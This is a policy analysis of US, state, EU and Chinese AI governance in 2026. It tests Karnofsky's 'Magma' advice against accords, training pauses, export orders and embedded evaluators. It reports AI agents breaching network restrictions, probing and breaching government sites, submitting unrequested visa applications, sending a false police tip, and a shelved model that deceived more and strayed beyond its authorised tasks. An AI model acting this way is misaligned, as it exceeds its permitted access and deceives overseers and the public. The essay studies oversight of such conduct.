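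The work most likely to affect companies is a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Michael, one of the officials most wary of regulation, is in charge of building it. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate working group on the accord.

The leaders had already dealt with a case in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. They warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", Stan reported. The group cannot fine anyone, but companies had reason to take the warning seriously because the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models off the market in June.

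Another idea is for Clayton to let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) mentions it alongside recommendations from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations. American stockbrokers already have such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Under a federal agency's supervision, it can fine its members or expel them from the business. An AI version with similar powers would come closer to IAIA than anything in the accord does, but without those powers it would be little more than the regular meetings the companies have already promised.

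### The case for self-policing

Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the signing, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Kupor, who has given the fullest reasons for that preference, argues that AI changes so quickly that fixed legislation could become obsolete almost immediately.

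He has a good case against laws that include technical details such as the EU's compute threshold, but the accord's provisions contain none. Congress could require every large developer to have an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee, and leave the tests for others to update. Illinois has already passed such an audit requirement. The risk that a law will become outdated therefore calls for careful drafting, but it is a weak reason to leave the four layers voluntary.

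Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards have consequences under securities law severe enough to rival traditional government oversight. They are probably thinking of a case in which an auditor tells the board that a company cannot reliably contain its models, while the company tells investors that its safeguards work. When this comes out and the share price falls, shareholders sue, and the directors cannot say they did not know. Such a lawsuit can cost far more than the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53.

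This could make directors more careful, but it leaves a large gap, because a company that never hires the auditor never receives the damaging report. Securities law therefore makes ignoring the accord riskier only for a company that has already carried out much of it.

The law also protects investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. A model might injure people who own no shares even if the company has misled no shareholders. Companies can also reduce the risk of being sued by disclosing danger in general terms. Basu, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who bought after such a warning would struggle to argue that they had not been told AI was dangerous, although they could still sue over a false statement about a particular safeguard.

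The pressure would also be greater on some companies than on others. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, but OpenAI has put off its listing. Fraud rules apply to private share sales too, but a private company does not have to publish the regular reports on which investors base many lawsuits.

### Bans on superintelligence and on AI that builds AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The magazine's main objection is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

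For a company in Magma's position, the pause would matter more than the new department because it would hold back every American developer at once, though it would not hold back foreign ones. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in an early December speech and again urged a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). The bill has not become law.

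In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor, and says that by some estimates this could happen as soon as next summer. Evidence that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's development had alarmed people in the field, and OpenAI had published similar but less alarming evidence.

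Casar's narrower ban fits the 2022 scenarios better than most laws passed since, because it would directly target what Magma does with Alex inside the company.

It is hard to say when the banned activity begins, because a company could move in small steps from a model that writes some of its successor's code to one that trains the successor on its own, with each step useful and apparently harmless. Some advocates of "pacing" AI would instead limit the share of computing power that a company can use for research and development. Inspectors could measure that more easily, though a company could still make dangerous progress within the limit.

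Other proposals would regulate recursive self-improvement without necessarily banning it. Representative Lori Trahan added it to her revised FRONTIER Act as a new category of catastrophic risk. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended that California have the power to "cap" recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The state's vetoed SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut a model down, but the report's proposal would let the state give the order. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, said he would work with the legislature to carry out the recommendations.

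The main argument against relying on these bills is that legislatures may not act in time. Karnofsky's scenario gave Magma about a year's notice, and some people now think there is no more time than that. Paul Christiano, the former CAISI adviser, put the chance of superintelligence within one year at perhaps one third on the current path, and thought people would probably need to slow the process somehow. Hashim and colleagues accept that federal legislation looks unlikely if only a few months remain. They argue that the states offer the best chance of fast action, and point out that Congress can move quickly when it wants to.

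The journalist Kelsey Piper calls it "a terrible plan" to give up on legislation and treaties and hope to persuade AI companies to slow down on their own. The accord gives her view some support, since companies under no legal pressure promised checks but not a slowdown. Trump, who can veto a federal bill, said on the day of the signing that he would not "stifle" the technology.

The Chinese government was also planning new AI rules, which bears on a standard objection to any American pause, the fear of losing to China. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Such standards could apply during training, before many American rules take effect. That month an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory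 journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). These were still plans, and they do not show that China would slow down if the United States did, but they make it harder to assume that China would refuse to discuss it. Bessent has said the United States will propose a joint warning system for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*.

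### A president's accord and the companies' enforcement

The accord involves government only weakly and is largely compatible with the minimal state role assumed in 2022. Officials do not examine models under it, and each company decides how to respond to an auditor's findings. Karnofsky could have included the same agreement in his 2022 story, signed by Magma and its rivals without a president present, and the plot would not have changed.

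Trump's part in the accord still had some value, because he got six competitors who openly disagreed about safety to sign one text. IAIA was supposed to broker this sort of agreement, and would have relied on the quality of its advice. Trump could also rely on the companies knowing that his administration had recently shut off Anthropic's best models.

Signing in public may also have created a little legal risk. The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, as it has done with privacy promises. California is already suing OpenAI partly for misleading the public about its precautions. But a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise with no deadline and no definition of an adequate audit.

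The reporting system could change this judgement more than the accord could. If companies had to use it, the federal government would recover some of the information it gave up when Trump revoked Biden's order, and might learn of accidents that SB 53 does not cover. Michael would need legal authority to require companies to use it, which the task force does not have.

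## Whether government action changed what developers did

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced a halt to training its most capable models. On 28 September, the day before six AI companies signed the accord, it said it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Officials in California and Brussels were looking into the company at the time, so government action might explain both decisions. OpenAI might instead have held back because its own staff were worried, as Karnofsky hoped Magma would.

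### Required, prompted or chosen

One way to judge whether government action changed what developers did is to classify each important safety decision as required by a government, prompted by a government, or made by the company alone. A government required a decision if a law or order left the company no lawful alternative. It prompted a decision if officials asked for it or government testers found the problem it addressed, but the company could still have refused. Any other decision counts as the company's own.

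The test understates deterrence. A company may act early because it expects a lawsuit, or another order like the one that shut off Anthropic's models in June. Companies seldom admit to that, so the test counts such decisions as voluntary. It may also overstate governments' influence when they find flaws that a company was about to find anyway.

| Decision | Date | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
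| OpenAI repairs security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | 2025 | Prompted by CAISI's findings |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to vetted companies | April 2026 | Company alone |
| OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Required by California's SB 53 |
| Anthropic shuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Required by an export order, though the order covered only foreign nationals |
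| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved partners | June 2026 | Prompted by the White House |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Announced August 2026 | Company alone |
| OpenAI and Anthropic hold models back from British testers | September 2026 | Prompted by the White House |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | September 2026 | Company alone |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Company alone |
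| Anthropic and OpenAI take in outside evaluators | October and November 2026 | Company alone, soon after the accord called for outside checks |

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first pause and does not mention any government. The reasons were the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own Preparedness Framework. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, on the models it meant to release next. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while staff gathered evidence from smaller runs.

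OpenAI wrote that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system needs about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. Staff are expected to stop the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal policy already committed it to pausing at the critical threshold, and that it had never before paused for safety reasons. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so such a commitment could become a legal duty. But OpenAI treats its Preparedness Framework as separate from the document it wrote for regulators and uses it for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", which would make the commitment voluntary. A prosecutor might disagree, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

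Even a legally enforceable promise is weak if the company can change it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. It also reported that Anthropic did not think it needed to pause its own most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. The two leading developers reached different conclusions within days of each other, and the one that stopped bore the disadvantage alone, whereas a government could have restrained both.

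The second pause also followed an accident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent practising a search task on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough to continue, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

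Government pressure was greater this time. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, but President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The pause still counts as OpenAI's own decision, because its stated cause was a failure that OpenAI's staff had found and no official is known to have asked for a pause. Fear of what California or the EU might do next may have made the decision easier.

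OpenAI also decided on its own when to end the pause. On 23 October it said it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the end of the pause to 1 October, so the public apparently learned of the restart about three weeks after it happened.

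OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company took the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and acknowledged that it could not yet match their rigour. In those industries, a regulator reviews the documents and can reject them. OpenAI writes and approves its own, and in September it had accepted one that contained a false assumption. A regulator might also have missed the mistake, but it would not have had a training schedule to protect.

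### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model was due in October and was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traced the decision to the company's own researchers. Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), said the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

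Those are alignment failures, which the company's tests covered but the hacking benchmark under Order 14409 was not designed to find. The government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and an equally thorough review of GPT-6.1 could have missed that the model deceived people more often.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, especially from a company whose agents had just broken into another firm. The decision also delayed the product line by only about a month, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Both facts weaken the case as evidence of self-restraint. Stronger evidence would be OpenAI holding back a model that it could not fix, that customers wanted, and that rivals were about to match.

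### Releases and safeguards that governments changed

The US government changed two releases in June. The export order kept Anthropic's best models off the market until the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June. According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), the department had first reviewed national security concerns. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (CNN, 2026) reported that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Although this was only a request, Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which is closer control than most licensing systems exercise.

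OpenAI complied with the White House's request to restrict the release of GPT 5.6 but objected publicly. It said keeping advanced tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders would leave critical infrastructure more exposed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Brad Carson, who runs a political group that favours AI safety rules, supported the power to recall a dangerous model but told CNN that the administration's approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

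The delays were short, about 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI. OpenAI's own decisions that summer and autumn delayed it longer than the government did.

Government testers have had a steadier influence through the flaws they report. In 2025, OpenAI credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards, in addition to the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one weakness the testers found led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them. The companies might not have made these improvements as soon on their own, but the improvements all concerned outsiders misusing or hijacking a model, and none changed how a company trained its models.

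A White House request in September also prompted a decision that ended the British institute's early access to new models, which reduced outside testing.

### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the clearest case of a government pressing a company to loosen its limits. When Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage military systems, and lets the Pentagon shut a company out of contracts.

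The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that it should decide how its forces use a lawful tool, because an elected government answers to courts and voters for that use and a software company does not. But Anthropic was refusing only two uses, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Hegseth's label went further than ending a contract, and it showed other developers that limiting military use could hurt their business.

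The dispute was still disrupting government work in June, when Nextgov reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5. Trump had just given the agency's director the job of deciding which models were dangerous enough to review. Nextgov covered the end of the export order in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

Officials had reportedly heard of a way around the model's safeguards before they imposed the export order, and the changes Anthropic made before they lifted it concerned cybersecurity. This suggests a security motive, though the order might also have been retaliation. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, noted that the order came after the Pentagon's label and that the Commerce Department never explained it.

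Anthropic refused to lift the two limits, so under the test the decision counts as the company's own. Unlike the other decisions in that category, this one went against the wishes of the company's government. Karnofsky's plans allowed for a government that races ahead recklessly or one that Magma chooses as a partner, but they barely addressed a home government that punishes Magma for being too careful.

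### What governments learned, and when

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of the breach until September, so it could not respond before then. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

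Australia had no frontier AI law that set a deadline for reporting incidents, and foreign laws would have been little help. Developers send incident reports to California under SB 53 and to Brussels under the AI Act, but neither law requires them to notify a government whose computers their agent has entered.

American authorities also waited to be told about incidents. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Condon reports that OpenAI's agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The agents also found access keys for Education Department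 data but collected only public information. Those incidents happened over the summer, and OpenAI disclosed them on 25 September.

Some of the delay probably comes from poor monitoring, as it did with the Hugging Face attack. A legal duty to monitor would therefore help governments more than a shorter reporting deadline would.

OpenAI's disclosure improved in the autumn. On 16 September it described six more incidents and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases (Fortune, October 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*). The change came about three weeks after the AI Office's first formal requests for information, and California was also investigating. Neither had ordered OpenAI to publish the cases, but deterrence seems most likely to have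 worked here. Any effect was incomplete, since California says OpenAI told its investigators about far more losses of control than it told the public.

In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. The agreement could help the two governments warn each other quickly, but American officials could pass on only what companies had told them or what they had found out themselves.

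### Private evaluators inside the companies

Much of the monitoring that Karnofsky assigned to IAIA now falls to private organisations. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access much like its own employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

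This is a large improvement on the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1, when Anthropic could edit the summary. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. METR has only the access Anthropic grants, whereas a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, shows what an outsider with good access can find. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk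 if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That finding will not hold indefinitely. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each more capable model removes some of that protection. METR could only publish its view, whereas a regulator that reached the same view could make stronger monitoring a condition of further training.

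OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI included Transluce even though it had reported in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed that report when Condon wrote.

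These arrangements resemble the private version of IAIA quite closely. METR now works inside two rival companies and can compare their precautions, a job Karnofsky thought suited a neutral body. METR also studies misalignment. But like the British institute, it depends on the companies' consent, and it has even less standing to object if a company withdraws it.

Governments had some influence here, since both companies had signed the September accord. But Anthropic's announcement came 16 days later, too soon for the accord alone to have caused such a complicated arrangement.

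### Models that companies keep for themselves

On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

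Such a decision would look cautious and would also take the models beyond the reach of most outside checks.

| Rule or agreement | What brings a model within it | Effect on a model the company never releases |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing it on the EU market, with some duties starting earlier | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Training above the compute threshold | Company sends the state confidential summaries of the risk from internal use |
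| Order 14409 | A planned release, if the developer volunteers | None |
| CAISI and UK institute testing | The developer's consent | Possible, but only by invitation |
| September 2026 accord | Training or deployment | Covered, with no penalty for a breach |

California may therefore have received more official information about these models than any other government. But the summaries contain the company's own assessment, normally arrive every three months, and give the state no power to stop anything. At the current pace, a company could train a model and start using it for research between two summaries.

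After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had no occasion to submit the model for federal review, however troubling the model's behaviour. OpenAI now requires its own review before a model moves from research to use by staff, which is the right point for a check, but no government takes part in that review.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. These include research clusters, so the duty could apply long before release. It would help contain a model like the one that reached Hugging Face, but officials would not learn from it how much a well-contained model was contributing to the design of its successor.

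## Which advice to AI companies should change

Karnofsky's advice from 2022 and 2023 let a company like Magma choose which government to tell about a dangerous model, and when. By January 2027 a large developer in San Francisco will have reporting duties to three American states and the EU, and federal officials will expect to see its best models before release. Most of the advice still makes sense, but the parts about timing, secrecy and contact with officials should change.

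### The advice of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Karnofsky wrote mainly for a careful company with a lead over its rivals. *What AI companies can do today to help* (Karnofsky, 2023) added preparations that a company could make years earlier. It could adopt a legal form that lets directors put public safety before profit, and choose staff and investors who would accept a costly delay. It could also decide in advance whom to notify about a dangerous model and when to approach the government. That July, in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he described four things that would help: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI lab, and information security. A company could do much of this without government involvement.

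| Advice | What it assumed about governments | What has changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a lead to delay for safety | They neither use up the lead nor make rivals wait | Officials held back two companies' models in June 2026; no law makes every rival wait | Amend |
| Secure model weights | Companies can do most of the work alone | California and the EU require protections; the strongest ones need state help | Stands, with earlier help |
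| Make agreements with other developers | They let leading rivals cooperate | The president hosted one accord; competition law still limits others | Amend |
| Share information only with cautious actors | The company decides who is cautious | Laws now name some of the recipients | Fails for safety reports, stands for weights and methods |
| Produce tests and standards for everyone | They may adopt them later | They have adopted some | Stands |
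| Deploy safe systems to reduce the risk from others | They are willing partners | They also restrict who gets access, and may punish limits on use | Amend |
| Approach governments carefully, through existing relationships | The company picks the moment | Some reporting begins during training | Fails on timing |

Delaying for safety is still good advice, but Magma can no longer assume that it will control how its whole lead is used. Karnofsky expected competitors to determine how long it could wait, but in June 2026 the US government reduced the leads of both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company should now plan for government delays to use up part of its lead, and it should ask for rules that delay its rivals for just as long.

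The security advice has held up best. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky had already written in 2023 that governments were often better than companies at stopping determined thieves. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan for a company also called Magma, recommends involving those agencies while the company is still designing its defences. These agencies have years of experience breaking into companies and methods that private testers lack. But a company should agree on terms before involving them, since the Pentagon has already punished Anthropic for limiting military use of its models.

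Agreements between developers need more official help than the original advice suggested. Karnofsky thought rivals might buy shares in each other or even merge, so they would have less reason to race. Competition law restricts such deals between leading companies. Winter and Bullock want exemptions or official guidance so that labs can exchange safety information without legal risk (*Radical Optionality*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on capability in November that would go well beyond exchanging information, so companies would have even more reason to get permission first.

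Under selective sharing, a company can give almost anyone information that mainly makes AI safer, but should give information that also makes AI more powerful only to careful developers. Magma can still follow this sensible rule with its rivals. But if it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it must send the AI Office an unredacted safety framework whether or not it considers the Office careful. Winter and Bullock suggest that companies publish what is harmless and report sensitive details confidentially to a government office, preferably a federal one, because they doubt that individual states can handle such details securely. Magma therefore needs to prepare both a public and a confidential version of its safety evidence before anyone asks for them.

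The work on tests and standards is the clearest success. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also says ideas in these frameworks helped inform California's and New York's laws and the EU's Code. Karnofsky hoped voluntary standards would spread in roughly this way.

Karnofsky also wanted Magma to sell tools that find and repair security flaws, possibly only to countries that let IAIA monitor their AI projects. In June the Commerce Department itself restricted who could be a customer, excluding all foreign nationals. A company that wants its models to strengthen other people's defences should agree on the recipients with officials well before release. Otherwise a hospital or power company that depends on the model could suddenly lose access to it.

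The advice about approaching governments has held up worst. In his February 2023 piece for companies, Karnofsky generally opposed trying to get governments to pay more attention to AI, though he thought relationships with policymakers could be useful. A reader, Sam Ward, agreed with almost everything else but thought the technology industry's habit of playing down government involvement "seems maladaptive when applied to AGI", meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview supports Ward's view, because officials responded to it within hours. But Karnofsky was right to worry about how they would react, since by September the White House was asking companies to keep new models from British testers.

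### Magma in January 2027

Suppose Magma is based in San Francisco, earns more than $500 million a year, sells in Europe and has signed the Code. It expects to finish training a transformative model in January 2028. If the current rules stay, its calendar looks like this.

| When | What happens | Who receives the information or tests the model | Can Magma refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Magma gives notice within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations | European Commission | No, if it will sell the model in the EU |
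| Within four weeks of that notice | Magma confirms its safety framework, including when it expects to reach a new tier of risk | AI Office, within five business days | Not as a signatory |
| January 2027 | Magma publishes its framework for the state laws and registers in New York | The public and state officials | No |
| About every three months in 2027 | Magma summarises the risks from internal use | California, confidentially | No |
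| At any time during development | Magma asks whether the model would pass the secret hacking threshold | Federal officials | Yes |
| At any time, by agreement | Outsiders test the model | CAISI, the British institute or a private evaluator | Yes |
| After a reportable incident | Magma reports within 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California | State officials, and the AI Office for serious incidents | No |
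| Early 2028, before trusted partners get the model | Federal review of up to 30 days | CAISI and other federal reviewers | Yes, at some risk |
| By the day of release | Magma completes its EU Model Report and publishes its California transparency report | AI Office and the public | No |
| During 2028 | First annual audit under Illinois law | An independent auditor | No |

The AI Office could also demand to test the model if Magma's documents left serious questions unanswered, but it is legally uncertain whether it could do so before Magma puts the model on sale. Magma is not obliged to tell the federal government or Britain that it is training a transformative model. California will probably learn more than the federal government about how Magma is using the model internally.

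The 30-day federal review is a modest burden on the schedule. Thirty days is about 4 percent of a 24-month lead (30 of 730 days) and 16 percent of a 6-month lead (30 of 183). The 90-day review in the draft that Trump dropped would have taken 12 to 49 percent of those leads. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, and 30 days is roughly 14 to 25 percent of that gap.

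These figures overstate the setback to Magma if it keeps improving its safeguards while officials test the model, or if its closest rivals also have to wait for reviews. They understate it if the review ends with a request to limit the release, or if Magma submits several models in turn. Three full reviews would take up nearly half of a 6-month lead.

The timing of federal access is a more serious problem than its length. It depends on a planned release, and by then Magma may have spent months using the model to design its successor. Magma would do better to invite CAISI, the British institute and a private evaluator such as METR to test the model before its own researchers start relying on it. The testing could take the same 30 days, but Magma would get the results in time to act on them.

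Magma should also ask for tests of whether the model deceives its developers, which the federal hacking benchmark does not cover. The evaluators would need details of how Magma trained the model and examples of its worst behaviour, including any Magma would prefer not to publish.

The June export order suggests that Magma should also prepare to lose staff suddenly. An order that covered foreign employees could remove the people who run containment or monitor the model. Magma should know beforehand who would replace them, and whether it could safely keep the model running at all, if a similar order arrived late on a Friday.

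### Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known attempt to turn advice like Karnofsky's into company rules. It defined levels of capability and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

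On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

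Anthropic also gave a scientific reason. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests were too simple to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish. A company in that position can add safeguards as a precaution, but it has only weak evidence to persuade its rivals or a government.

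Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same main parts.

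Slow government action was another of Anthropic's reasons, and it became outdated very quickly. In February the company wrote that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level" and that government engagement was not "happening organically" as AI crossed new thresholds. Six weeks later it announced Mythos Preview, and by June there was an executive order. Officials had responded to a model crossing a threshold, much as Anthropic had hoped when it wrote its 2023 policy. But they responded to hacking, and Anthropic's February description of federal policy was still fairly accurate for misalignment in December.

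Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in 2025, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He acknowledged that people could easily have thought the old policy bound the company to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the comments, he said he had always expected such commitments to work by leading to regulation. His earlier writing had included "escape clauses", which would let a company stop complying if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. He also wrote, "We can’t leave this up to the companies".

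On the clauses, his critics reasonably replied that Anthropic could have said so in the policy if it had meant its promise to depend on its competitors. One commenter reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another objected that Anthropic treated political will as beyond its control, when the company could have told the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted safety promises from any lab.

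In February 2023, Karnofsky suggested that companies make commitments about hard decisions but generally keep them non-binding, because nobody could foresee the details. Now that SB 53 makes published frameworks binding, companies write two kinds of document. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate document for the law, which it calls its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic puts its more ambitious goals in the roadmap.

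Magma should now put its conditions for a pause in the document that California can enforce, with an escape clause that specifies which actions by competitors would release it from the commitment. A narrow, enforceable promise is worth more than a sweeping one that the company can withdraw. The clause would also show officials exactly what Magma needs from its rivals before it can pause.

### Building state capacity before regulating

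Winter and Bullock published their essay on 20 April 2026, less than two weeks after the Mythos announcement. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but to spend lavishly on building the capacity to regulate it well. They share Karnofsky's fear that early rules will be wrong and hard to remove. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home recording, which personal computers made largely obsolete soon after it passed.

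That fear led Karnofsky to advise governments to keep their options open mainly by holding back, though he also wanted them to recruit knowledgeable staff. Winter and Bullock share the fear but argue that a government without experts, secure channels for information and flexible legal powers has few options to keep. Putting these in place takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably start too late.

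They propose confidential reporting by developers, more government testing and better standards for securing model weights. They would protect employees who report serious dangers even when the company has broken no law, since releasing a model like Mythos without warning would probably have been legal. Governments could also keep a "reserve corps" of private experts to call on in an emergency. Once the reporting system is working, independent auditors could check a company's plans and whether it follows them.

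The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock use the word "radical" when discussing it. They argue that if AI may change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing can still be worth paying for.

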